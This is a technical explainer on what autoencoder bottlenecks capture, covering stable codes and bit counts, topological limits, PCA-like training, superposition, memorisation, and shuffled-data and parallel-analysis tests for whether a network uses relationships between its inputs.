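εₙ(K) ≤ C (n + 1)⁻ʳ · sup (m + 1)ʳ δ*ₘ(K)

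The supremum runs over all widths m, and C depends only on r and γ. If the error of stable codes falls at least as fast as m⁻ʳ as the width m grows, the error of n-bit codes must fall at least as fast as n⁻ʳ. So a set that needs many bits can't have stable codes whose error falls quickly with their width.

The proof bounds the number of inputs a stable code can keep apart. Suppose that m latents reconstruct every data point inside a ball of radius δ to within δ/8. Choose as many of these points as possible that are at least δ/2 apart. Their reconstructions are at least δ/4 apart. The decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most γ, so their codes are at least δ/(4γ) apart. The encoder also stretches distances by a factor of at most γ, so these codes all lie within γδ of the code for the ball's centre. An m-dimensional space has room for at most (1 + 16γ²)ᵐ such codes.

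Halving the radius of uncertainty therefore takes at most log₂(1 + 16γ²) bits per latent, which is about 4 bits for γ = 1 and 17 bits for γ = 100. Repeating the step for smaller and smaller balls gives the inequality. A latent can still carry more bits as the required precision rises, but each halving adds only a limited number.

The inequality concerns the rate at which errors fall, not the error of a single network. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an m-dimensional ball, which m latents can reproduce perfectly and stably but no finite number of bits can. They also proved a result in the other direction for Euclidean distance and its infinite-dimensional version. If 2ⁿ balls of radius ε cover a set, then some code with 26n latents and Lipschitz constants of at most 2 has an error of at most 3ε. For power-law rates, stable widths and entropy numbers therefore fall at the same rate.

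Continuity alone gives no such link. Cohen and colleagues take one point on each of infinitely many perpendicular axes, with the points' distances from the origin slowly shrinking towards zero. The encoder outputs the distance for each of the first k points and gives the same value for all later ones, which causes only a small error because they are all close to the origin. The decoder follows straight lines from each point to the next. One latent is therefore enough for any accuracy, and the manifold width is zero, although the number of bits needed rises steeply with the accuracy. The encoder never stretches distances, but the decoder's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as k grows. If the n-th distance is 1/(1 + log₂ n), the decoder has to stretch distances by a factor of at least 7,800 by the 1,024th point.

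Stable recovery also takes more numbers when the data are sparse. Suppose that at most s of N inputs are non-zero and the encoder computes only weighted sums. Cohen and colleagues note that 2s sums are enough to recover the inputs exactly, but not stably. The standard stable methods use a multiple of s·log(N/s) sums. The extra factor of log(N/s) resembles the number of bits needed to identify each non-zero input.

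Cohen and colleagues obtain almost the same inequality, with a logarithmic loss, without a Lipschitz bound on the encoder. They require only that the codes stay within a bounded region and that the decoder satisfy a Lipschitz-type condition. This matters for the cell and row constructions because their encoders are steep only in places that contain almost no data.

However, a steep decoder does not prove packing. *Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (Migliore, 2026) studies the electromagnetic fields that an antenna or scattering object can produce when a few controls vary. As the object grows relative to the wavelength, the number of controls stays the same, but the set of possible fields stretches and contains a larger number of distinguishable fields. At a fixed accuracy, the number of balls needed to cover a d-dimensional set is roughly the set's volume divided by the volume of one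 d-dimensional ball. A decoder with the same number of latents must therefore become steeper, unless distant control settings produce nearly identical fields. Migliore's trained autoencoders were consistent with this prediction.

When a decoder traces a row curve with 100 rows, its single latent captures a relationship between x and y if the data lie exactly on the curve, but only packs the data into one number if they fill the square. The decoder's Lipschitz constant is the same in both cases, and the typical error is 0 for the curve and 0.0029 for the square. With measurement noise of 0.01, the two datasets would be nearly impossible to tell apart.

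### When the right width still fails

A large error can be misleading too. A circle is one-dimensional, but any continuous encoder with one latent leaves a large error somewhere on it. The proof above applies with the circle itself as the data, and it shows that some pair of opposite points has the same code. On a circle of radius 1, the worst-case error is therefore at least 1, which is no better than always outputting the centre. A single angle describes every point on the circle, as in the networks of Marron and colleagues, but an encoder that outputs the angle isn't continuous, because it has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0.

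The problem extends from circles to all closed manifolds, which are smooth shapes of finite size without an edge, such as the surface of a ball. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) prove that if the number of latents equals the dimension of such a shape, the worst-case error is at least the shape's reach. The reach is the radius of the thickest tube that fits around the shape without running into itself. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1.

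Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, trained a one-latent autoencoder on points spaced evenly around a circle. It reconstructed most of the circle well but tore it open at one place, where the loss was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. Nothing distinguished this place from the rest of the circle. When they used fewer training points in one region, the tear moved there. Even with only 20 training points, the worst loss was about ten times the typical one. A second latent removed the tear, although the network could then copy its two inputs. A sphere with two latents gave a similar result, with a hole instead of a tear.

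In particle physics, researchers use autoencoders to find unusual collisions by their large reconstruction errors. The possible energies and momenta of a fixed number of particles form a space with the topology of a sphere. An autoencoder with as many latents as that space has dimensions will therefore flag some ordinary collisions as anomalies.

*Prediction Is Not a Sufficient Memory State* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a continuous encoder needs more latents to handle all situations than to handle any one of them. The encoder receives a line through the origin of a d-dimensional space and a vector of length at most 1. The decoder receives the same line and the code, and has to output the part of the vector that lies along the line. For any one line, a single signed number is enough. Across all lines, a continuous encoder with fewer than d latents has a worst-case error of 1, the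 same as always outputting zero, while d latents are enough to bring the error to zero. The sign causes the difficulty, because no continuous rule can choose a positive direction for every line.

Adding latents solves the problem for closed shapes, and the number needed has an upper limit. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites Whitney's theorem that a smooth p-dimensional manifold fits into 2p dimensions without crossing itself. Two latents are therefore enough for any closed curve, even a knotted one. *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (Ballini, Gambarini and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 2a + 1 latents for the solutions of certain differential equations, where a is the number of adjustable parameters plus one for time. A network that needs twice as many latents as the data have dimensions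 may still have captured all the structure in the data.

Kvalheim and Sontag proved in 2023 that if the width does equal the dimension, networks can confine the large errors to an arbitrarily small part of the data that contains none of a given finite set of training points. The proof cuts the shape so that it can lie flat, as one cuts a ring to lay it out as a strip, and allows large errors only near the cut. For a circle, these errors fall on one tiny arc. The average squared error can therefore be as small as desired.

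The cell construction and a code of the right width can both achieve a small average error, but their errors are in different places. At the right width, the well-reconstructed part of a connected shape can remain in one piece, so a smooth path through the code gives a smooth path through the data. The reconstruction can also be perfect everywhere outside the cut if the encoder and decoder can be any smooth functions. When there are fewer latents than dimensions, Kvalheim and Sontag's 2025 theorem gives a positive lower bound on the error in every open patch of the data, though the bound is lower for smaller patches. A narrow code can make these local errors tiny only with a steep encoder or decoder.

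Both theorems concern which networks exist, so they don't establish which ones training will find. In Kvalheim and Sontag's 2023 experiments, one training run kept the well-reconstructed part of the data in one piece, and another broke it up.

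## What training makes of a narrow layer

Designers set the weights of the digit-packing networks by hand. Ordinary autoencoders start with random weights, which gradient descent adjusts in small steps to lower the error. The kind of code they learn depends on the activation functions, the distribution of each input and the number of training examples.

### Linear autoencoders and correlation

The simplest trained autoencoder has one middle layer, no activation functions and a squared-error loss. Its solution is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first k of these directions span the k-dimensional subspace that reproduces the data with the least squared error.

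A linear autoencoder with k latents learns this subspace, but Plaut (2018) points out in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that its weights are not the principal directions themselves. This is because the encoder can apply any invertible k-by-k matrix to the code as long as the decoder undoes it (*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, 2019), just as either x or 2x can be the code for a line. The 2019 paper proves that a penalty on the squared weights makes the principal directions recoverable from the decoder.

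PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each input and how closely each pair of inputs follows a straight line. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the principal directions have variances 1 + |ρ| and 1 − |ρ|. A single latent keeps the direction with the larger variance, so the error is 1 − |ρ|. The error is 0 when the points lie on a line and 1 when the inputs are independent. It is also 1 when the points are spread evenly around a circle, because the correlation is 0 even though a single angle determines both inputs.

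A linear autoencoder therefore misses many relationships, but it also can't pack unrelated inputs into fewer numbers. If d inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, k latents leave an average error of 1 − k/d per input. Given enough data, a lower error means that the inputs are correlated.

Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed data with a relationship that does not appear in the covariance matrix. Each data point combines random noise with two hidden factors, λ and ν, which act along fixed directions u and v. In their main example, λ is normally distributed, and ν is −√2 if λ lies between about −0.67 and 0.67 and +√2 otherwise. λ therefore determines ν completely, but their correlation is zero because positive and negative values of λ balance out. They also adjusted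 the variance along v to match that of the noise in other directions.

They then trained autoencoders with a single hidden unit on data with 2,000 dimensions. The linear autoencoder's weights aligned only with u. With ReLU and several other activation functions, the weights also partly aligned with v. With tanh, an S-shaped function, they did not align with v, because tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically and here ν depends on the size of λ but not on its sign. For a dependence that first appears in the cube of λ, the theory predicts that the weights will align with v when the activation is tanh but not when it is ReLU.

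The linear autoencoder had the lower reconstruction error on both the training data and new data. This was inevitable because a single unit that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding can't do better than the linear projection onto its direction. But when the weights were used to predict a label that depended on v, the linear autoencoder's did no better than chance, while the ReLU autoencoder's did clearly better. Choosing the network with the lower reconstruction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that missed the relationship.

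### One-bit codes and sparse data

Real-valued latents leave open how many digits each one uses. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, removed this uncertainty by making every latent a single bit:

z = sign(Bx)
x̂ = Az

Here x contains d inputs, z contains n values of +1 or −1, and A and B are matrices of weights. The ratio r = n/d is the number of bits per input. Packing is impossible in such a network because each latent holds only one bit. The sign function also ignores the scale of the weights. With a smooth activation, small weights would keep the units nearly linear, and the network would behave like PCA.

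Their data are sparse. Each input is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/p, so its overall variance is 1. The inputs are independent, so the total correlation is zero, and the only structure to exploit is the large number of zeros.

For p = 1 there are no zeros, and earlier work had shown that the lowest possible error is

1 − 2r/π

With half a bit per input, r is 0.5 and the error is 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68, compared with 1 for a decoder that always outputs zero. Kögler and colleagues proved that gradient descent on sparse data also ends at an error of 1 − 1/π, whatever the value of p. The encoder follows the same path during training as it would on data without zeros.

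The proof treats a sparse vector as a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random mask of 0s and 1s. Each bit is the sign of a weighted sum over all the inputs, so masking the inputs has the same effect as masking the weights. When d is large, the effects of the mask average out. The theorem assumes random initial weights and a slightly idealised form of gradient descent. This version computes the best decoder at every step, keeps each row of B at length 1 and adds a little noise.

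This solution can be wasteful when few values are non-zero. If one value in twenty is non-zero, listing the positions and signs of the non-zero values takes about 0.34 bits per input on average. A decoder that fills in the average size at each listed position has an error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. This code uses about two thirds of the bits available at r = 0.5 and has about half the error of the earlier solution.

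For other distributions, simulated training ended in one of two arrangements. In the first, the rows of B are random perpendicular directions, so every bit depends on all the inputs. The error is then 1 − 2r/π for any independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second, each bit is simply the sign of one input, and the decoder ignores the inputs that have no bit. If the distribution is symmetric, the best guess for an input with a known sign is plus or minus its average size E|x|, which leaves an error of 1 − (E|x|)². The inputs without a bit have an error of 1, so the average is

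1 − r(E|x|)²

The second arrangement is better when the average size of an input, E|x|, is greater than √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the average size of a standard normal variable. Sparse Gaussian inputs never reach this threshold, because their average size is √(2p/π). Sparse ±1 inputs are 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise ±1/√p, so their average size is √p, which exceeds the threshold when p > 2/π, or about 0.64.

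Kögler and colleagues confirmed the switch with 200 inputs and one bit per input. At p = 0.3, training produced a random rotation with an error of about 0.36. At p = 0.7, it produced one bit for each input and an error of about 0.30. At p = 0.8, the error first fell to 0.36 and stayed there before dropping to 0.20. This plateau lasted longer the closer p was to the threshold, so someone who stopped training early could have mistaken the first arrangement for the final one. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that training always ends in whichever arrangement has the lower error.

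A more powerful decoder can recover part of what the linear one loses. In the first arrangement, the linear decoder's output for each input is a scaled copy of that input plus Gaussian noise:

output = μx + σg, with μ = r√(2/π) and σ² = r(1 − 2r/π)

At r = 0.5, μ is about 0.40 and σ about 0.58. If one value in twenty is non-zero, those values have a standard deviation of about 4.5, and their scaled copies are typically three times as large as the noise. The decoder can therefore push small outputs towards zero and leave large ones mostly unchanged. Kögler and colleagues added the function α₁x + α₂tanh(α₃x) to the end of the decoder and trained its three constants along with the weights. For sparse Gaussian data, the best function of this kind lowers the error at every value of p between 0 and 1. For Gaussian data without zeros, the best correction is linear, so it does not lower the error.

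Extra decoding layers reduced the error further when the researchers modelled them on an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the input and compares the estimate with the observed bits. Three such layers came close to the lowest possible error for a randomly rotated encoder. A deep decoder with ordinary fully connected layers did no better than the single added function, probably because it was hard to train.

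The experiments on real images used photographs of dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures. The researchers first whitened the images, transforming them linearly so that the pixels were uncorrelated and had variance 1, and then set a random subset of the pixels to zero. With a linear decoder, the error after training matched 1 − 2r/π, the value for Gaussian noise. Handwritten digits from MNIST gave similar results.

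With the added function, the error was lower on the masked photographs than on the unmasked ones, so the decoder did exploit the zeros. But it was no lower than on synthetic data whose values were independent and had a similar distribution. Whitening removes correlations but not every dependence between pixels, so edges and shapes still leave traces in the data. The autoencoder apparently made no use of them. (The comparison with independent values resembles a shuffled-data baseline.)

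### Superposition

Sparse inputs can also share latents without using more digits. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small autoencoder that compresses n features into m latents, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A feature here is one input, which stands for a property that a larger network might detect. Each feature is 0 most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each column of W is the direction in latent space that represents one feature.

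Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features and drops the rest, as PCA would. The researchers explain this with an approximate formula for the loss:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls when the network represents more features. The second term rises when their directions are not perpendicular, because each feature then changes the output for others. In a linear network, this interference always increases the loss by at least as much as representing an extra feature reduces it.

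The ReLU turns negative outputs into zeros, so when only one feature is active, interference that pushes the other outputs below zero does no harm. In one experiment with five features and two latents, a network trained on dense data represented only the two most important features. When features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has latents.

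An autoencoder can represent two features in one latent by giving them opposite signs. Let h = x₁ − x₂, and let the outputs be ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) give h = 0.8 and h = −0.5, and both come back unchanged. However, if both features are active, as in (0.8, 0.5), then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0).

If each feature is active with probability q, the expected squared error of this code is q²/3. Dropping one feature and always outputting its mean gives an expected error of q/3 − q²/4. At q = 0.1 the errors are about 0.003 and 0.031, and sharing has the lower error when q is below 4/7.

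The features are independent, so this code saves bits without using a relationship between the inputs. It also differs from packing, because 100x + y needs enough digits for both numbers at once, whereas h uses the same digits for whichever feature is active and adds only a sign to identify it. The code h gives a wrong answer when both features are active.

The number of features that can share a given number of latents is also limited. Elhage and colleagues derive that the number of latents must grow at least in proportion to nq·log(1/q). The number of weighted sums that standard methods use to recover sparse inputs stably has the same form.

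*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how, as a network fits more features into the same latents, the features move into nearly perpendicular directions and interfere with one another more. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which the network represents more features than it has latents but still drops some, from full representation, in which it represents them all.

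### From data points to features

Elhage and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of autoencoder on finite datasets and found that it can store the examples themselves. Their main experiment had 10,000 features and two latents. Each feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being active, so a typical example contained about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1.

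With few examples, the directions of the features formed no recognisable pattern, but the latent codes of the training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The codes in the circular solution to the N-bit encoder problem are arranged the same way, except that each stands for an input pattern instead of a training example. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited precision this network can memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length. The network thus memorises the examples in its weights and also packs them into two latents, which need more digits as the number of examples grows.

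When trained on many examples, the network represented five features as the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The shift to this arrangement began at around 700 examples and was complete by about 5,000. In between, the error on new data rose before it fell, an effect called double descent.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and saw the same change, but it began at about 100 examples and ended at about 20,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference in scale. Jermyn also found that making the features rarer changed the dataset size at which they appeared, but a stronger penalty on large weights didn't. Networks began to represent features once each had occurred about ten times in the dataset, though this pattern was less clear with more latents. When one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000,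 the network stored it in place of one of the five features.

The features in these experiments are independent apart from the rescaling, so even the solution that works on new data captures almost no relationship between inputs. It relies on the same sparse features recurring.

Larger autoencoders can store examples too, which is why repeatedly feeding the output back in often ends at a training example. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* describes the stored examples as attractors, points that nearby inputs converge to under repeated passes. The paper proves that an autoencoder trained on a single example stores it as an attractor. Networks can also store a sequence of examples if they learn to output the next example instead of the current one, and the paper proves that this stores examples more efficiently than autoencoding does.

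A more recent result is closer to the textbook's index code, which only identifies an example. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed denoising autoencoders with one hidden layer of ReLU units. These networks learn to reproduce a clean image from a noisy copy. If there are at least as many units as training examples and the examples point in sufficiently different directions, the loss has a local minimum where each active unit's weights are a scaled copy of a training example. A noisy version of a stored image then activates mainly the unit for that image, whose decoder weights contain the image to output.

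If the data instead form clusters with many examples each, the weights for a cluster span its leading principal directions, so the network roughly performs a separate PCA on each cluster. The theorem proves that these minima exist but not that training reaches them, though experiments on photographs of faces agreed with it. The weights looked like the faces themselves after training on five faces, but reflected general statistics of the data after training on 10,000. With uneven data, a single network can memorise examples from rare clusters and generalise on common ones, so there may be no single answer to whether it memorises.

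An autoencoder can also shift from memorisation to generalisation during training. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) followed an autoencoder with 128 latents as it trained on MNIST. Memorisation was strongest in the first passes through the data and gave way to generalisation later, while the number of attractors increased.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, change similarly as the dataset grows. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) compared generated images with the training set and with each other. As the training set grew, the models copied training images less often and more often produced images without close duplicates. At the transition, they also produced spurious images, which recurred among the outputs but weren't in the training set.

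### Why exact digit packing is hard to learn

Gradient descent favours smooth functions, a tendency called spectral bias. It changes each weight in proportion to the average, over the training examples, of the current error times the output's sensitivity to that weight. As long as the weights are moderate, this sensitivity varies gradually with the input. Errors that keep the same sign over a wide range of inputs therefore add up, and training corrects them first. Errors that alternate rapidly between positive and negative as the input changes largely cancel, so training corrects them more slowly.

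Reading the digits of a number requires a function that alternates rapidly. As the code t goes from 0 to 1, its first binary digit changes once and its tenth changes 1,023 times. We can measure how much of each digit a smooth function can pick up by counting the digit as −1 or +1, multiplying it by t and averaging over the range. The result is 1/4 for the first digit and 1/2,048 for the tenth, so a decoder that starts out nearly linear gets a signal about 500 times weaker for the tenth digit than for the first.

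This calculation assumes that the code already contains the digits, but the encoder doesn't produce such a code at the start of training either. Elhage and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has difficulty learning to pack because packing may require finely tuned approximations of jumps, with those in the encoder matching those in the decoder. Marron's network poses a further obstacle because it relies on rounding, which backpropagation ignores.

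None of this rules out coarser packing. Elhage and colleagues give an example for two inputs x and y between 0 and 1:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With Z = 3, the input (0.6, 0.2) gives t = (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. The decoder multiplies t by 3 to get 1.2 and splits this into 1 and 0.2. The 1 means that x is in the second third of its range, so the decoder outputs the middle of that third, 0.5, for x. It outputs 0.2 for y.

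If x and y are independent and uniform, the best linear code with one latent has a mean squared error of about 0.042 per input. A perfect packing code with Z = 3 lowers this to about 0.005. A network of continuous functions has to replace the code's jumps with steep ramps, which add error, but Elhage and colleagues calculated that the code still beats the linear one when the ramps are as wide as 0.1. They estimate that the encoder and decoder would need about 36 ReLU neurons in total. They doubt that large networks use such codes widely, because superposition is probably a better use of the neurons when features are sparse.

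Engineers have used numerical optimisation, without a neural network, to find a smooth form of packing. *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) looked for the best way to send two independent, normally distributed values as one number over a noisy channel. The resulting encoder works much like the row code for a square, but with a curve resembling a spiral. The search started from a spiral, so the result doesn't show that a random start would lead to one.

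Small recurrent networks provide the clearest evidence that training can teach a network to pack its inputs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The hidden state between reading and repeating is a bottleneck, and because the tokens are random, there is no relationship between them to exploit.

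Networks with 512 or 1,024 hidden values stored each position in its own set of directions. When the researchers swapped the values along those directions between two sequences, the output changed as intended in 91 and 100 per cent of cases. In networks with 48 or 64 values, such swaps never worked, although the networks repeated 95 to 97 per cent of sequences correctly. They stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude. To replace one token with another, the researchers added the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for that position. This worked in 83 per cent of cases for the 48-value network and 87 per cent for the 64-value network.

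The scales play the same role as the factors 1, 8 and 64 in Marron's code, but a network found them by gradient descent. A shortage of bits doesn't explain why the network used them, since nine tokens from a set of 30 contain about 44 bits, less than one bit for each of the 48 hidden values.

Training on random tokens does not always lead to packing, though. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained autoencoders that compress a whole passage of text into one vector. The best of them reproduced 92 per cent of the tokens in unseen passages of 512 tokens, using a vector of 1,024 numbers. Such a vector has room for a trivial code that stores one token per number, since a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens would need only 13 bits per number.

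The autoencoders' loss was far higher on random tokens than on real text, whereas this trivial code would have handled both equally well. Autoencoders that Badger trained on random tokens from the start made no progress. The codes for real text therefore seem to depend on regularities of language. The failed runs are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can learn to pack inputs in general, because a different architecture or training method might have succeeded, as the small recurrent networks did on much shorter sequences.

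## Testing with shuffled, random and unseen inputs

Badger's comparison of real text with random tokens can be adapted to any autoencoder. The experimenter removes the suspected relationship from the inputs, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the reconstruction gets worse. The test can use a trained network or a new one trained on the altered data. Detecting memorisation also requires inputs that were not in the training data.

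### Breaking the relationship in a frozen network

The quickest test keeps the autoencoder's weights fixed. The experimenter shuffles each column of the test set separately, so that the x of one example ends up next to the y of another. Every value still occurs as often as before, but x no longer helps to predict y.

The two hand-set networks from Marron's paper give opposite results on shuffled inputs. The packing network returns them exactly, because it stores each input in its own field, independently of the others. The line network always outputs 2x + 5 in place of y. If x runs from 0 to 15 and the shuffled y belongs to another point x*, the error on y is 2(x − x*). The mean squared error is 8 times the variance of x, or 8 × 21.25 = 170. A network that always output the average y would have a mean squared error of 85. An error above that level is strong evidence that the decoder computes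 y from x.

The altered inputs should stay within the range the network can handle. The packing network also fails when a number is too large for its field, and a tester who feeds it arbitrary integers could mistake this overflow for a broken relationship. Shuffling avoids this because it introduces no new values.

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on text in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*. Their encoder is the language model Llama-7b plus about 1 per cent extra trainable weights. It turns a passage of up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors, and the unmodified Llama-7b serves as the decoder. They trained the encoder on a large text collection to reproduce passages and to continue them, then tested it on three kinds of 512-token passage. BLEU, in the last column, measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the original.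 A perfect match scores 100.

| Passage | Loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Normal text with 1 added to each token's ID number | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random tokens | 4.55 | 0.2 |

The middle row is the most informative. Adding 1 to every ID number replaces each token with its neighbour in the vocabulary, which produces gibberish but loses no information. The altered text has the same entropy and total correlation as the original, so it can be encoded just as compactly, but the autoencoder still failed on it. A large error in a frozen network therefore shows that the network relies on a particular relationship, here the one between tokens of ordinary text, and not that the altered inputs lack any relationship.

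The mistakes on normal text also suggest that the code does more than pack the input. In one example, "The results prove" came back as "The experimental evidence proves". If the code only packed the tokens, damaging it would be more likely to produce unrelated tokens. However, the decoder is a language model, so it might turn almost any damaged code into plausible English.

*In-Context Former* (2024) describes another fourfold text compressor, whose reconstructions became steadily worse as the text became more random. The paper suggests that the compressor relies on semantic understanding rather than rote memorisation. The result supports the weaker claim that the compressor uses regularities in the text, since a network that used only the statistics of which words follow which would show the same decline.

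Other networks have turned out to use less structure than their task seemed to require. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied two networks that communicate about photographs. The sender receives two pictures, one marked as the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver gets the same pictures in random order and has to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver gets different pictures of the same two concepts, such as another beaver and another bayonet. The training pictures covered 463 concepts, with 100 photographs each.

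Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with vectors of random numbers. Networks trained on the easier game still picked the right vector 95 per cent of the time, and those trained on the harder game 87 per cent, where guessing would give 50. For more than 99 per cent of the random pairs, the sender's most probable symbol changed when the other vector became the target. The symbols therefore seem to describe how the target differs from its alternative rather than what it depicts. The sender's internal codes had also become less related to what the pictures showed. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

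These networks are not autoencoders. They only have to choose between two vectors, which takes one bit, so succeeding on noise is much easier for them than reconstructing it would be. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that such studies usually take their image features from a fixed, pretrained network. The results therefore concern how the symbols relate to those features, not how the communicating networks process images.

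### Retraining on shuffled data

A frozen network may do badly on shuffled inputs simply because they are unfamiliar. The shuffled-data baseline removes this explanation by training a new network on them:

1. Shuffle each column of the dataset separately. This preserves the distribution of each input and removes the relationships between inputs.
2. Train the same architecture from scratch on the shuffled data, with the same settings.
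3. Compare the two networks' errors on new examples, intact ones for the original network and shuffled ones for the other. Both networks need the same number of latents and the same precision for each latent.

Precision matters because a single latent with enough digits can store either kind of pair. If the latent can take 16 values (4 bits), the network can reconstruct the pairs on the line y = 2x + 5 exactly. For shuffled pairs, one reasonable code divides x and y into four groups each and outputs the average of each group, giving a mean squared error of 1.25 on x and 5 on y. If the latent can take 256 values (8 bits), the network can reconstruct both datasets exactly, and the difference in error disappears. An experimenter can keep precision equal by rounding the latent to the same number of levels in both networks.

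Trained networks often show a gap between intact and shuffled data even at full precision, because packing is hard to learn by gradient descent. The gap then shows that the intact data were easier to encode for this architecture and training method. If there is no gap, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may have packed its inputs, memorised its examples or used a property that shuffling preserves.

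Psychologists have an earlier, linear version of this baseline in factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. One way to choose the number of factors uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which is the variance along one principal direction, in units of the variance of a single test. If the tests were unrelated and the sample infinite, every eigenvalue would be 1, so the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed keeping the directions with eigenvalues above 1.

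In a finite sample, however, unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) therefore proposed generating random data to estimate how much of each eigenvalue is due to sampling error, a method later called parallel analysis. Psychometrika's 2016 retrospective gives Horn's example of 297 people measured on 65 ability variables, in which Kaiser's rule found 16 factors and Horn's method found 9.

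Horn generated new random numbers, but a widely used version from 1992 shuffles each column of the real data instead, as Dobriban explains in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017). The analyst keeps the first component if it is larger than a chosen percentile of the first components from many shuffles, then compares the second component with the shuffled second components, and stops at the first one that fails. Horn compared each component with the average from the random datasets, according to *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017), whereas later users often choose the 95th percentile.

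The threshold can be far from 1 when there are few examples. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied parallel analysis to AI models' benchmark scores, with 10,000 shuffles. For a set of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would have kept a second factor. But the 95th percentile for shuffled scores was 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only one. An autoencoder can also exploit chance dependence in a small dataset. *Topological Information Data Analysis* (2019) argues that shuffling a finite sample produces randomly chosen dependence, not true independence. One shuffle is therefore not enough, and the paper used 17 for its data on 21 genes.

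Dobriban explained mathematically why the method works. A factor raises or lowers many columns together in the same examples. After shuffling, these changes no longer coincide, so no single direction accounts for much of their variance, while independent noise looks the same. The proof requires many columns and factors that each affect more than a few of them.

With few columns, a strong factor can hide a weaker one, because shuffling leaves the strong factor's variance in the individual columns and so raises the apparent noise level above the weaker factor. Dobriban and Owen proposed removing the strong factors before testing for the rest. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that existing versions of parallel analysis are still sensitive to large signals. In an autoencoder, the inputs with the largest variance likewise dominate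 the total error, so it seems wise to compare the errors of individual inputs as well.

Parallel analysis also has the same limits as PCA. For points spread evenly around a circle, both eigenvalues are 1 before and after shuffling, so the method finds no relationship. A nonlinear autoencoder with one latent can reconstruct most of the circle well, but it would do much worse on the shuffled points, which fill a square.

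Kuratov and colleagues' experiment with random words resembles retraining, because they tuned a separate vector for each text, random or not. One vector was enough to recover 792 tokens of random words, whereas Ge and colleagues' autoencoder could not recover 512 random tokens from 128 vectors. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that Ge and colleagues' vectors could have held the random text and that their trained encoder had not learned to store it there.

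Kuratov and colleagues also found that one vector could reduce each model's uncertainty about a text by a roughly fixed number of bits. If the uncertainty was below that limit, the model could reproduce the text perfectly from the vector. If it was above, the excess remained. Random words followed nearly the same pattern as books. In the older Pythia models, the vector supplied more bits for random words than for books, 1,108 compared with 793 in Pythia-1.4B. The random text was not perfectly random, because a dictionary word can consist of several tokens and the first ones help to predict the rest.

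### Holding out examples and combinations

A network with enough weights can memorise shuffled examples as well as real ones, so its training error is low on both datasets. A network that packs its inputs into fewer numbers would also have low error on both. Testing on examples that the networks did not train on can tell them apart, because only the packing network can encode them.

Suppose the training data contains all sixteen pairs on the line y = 2x + 5 except (7, 19). A network that has learned the line returns the missing pair exactly. A lookup table returns the nearest stored pair, (6, 17) or (8, 21), with a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. If the training data had included all sixteen pairs, testing on them could not have distinguished the network from the table.

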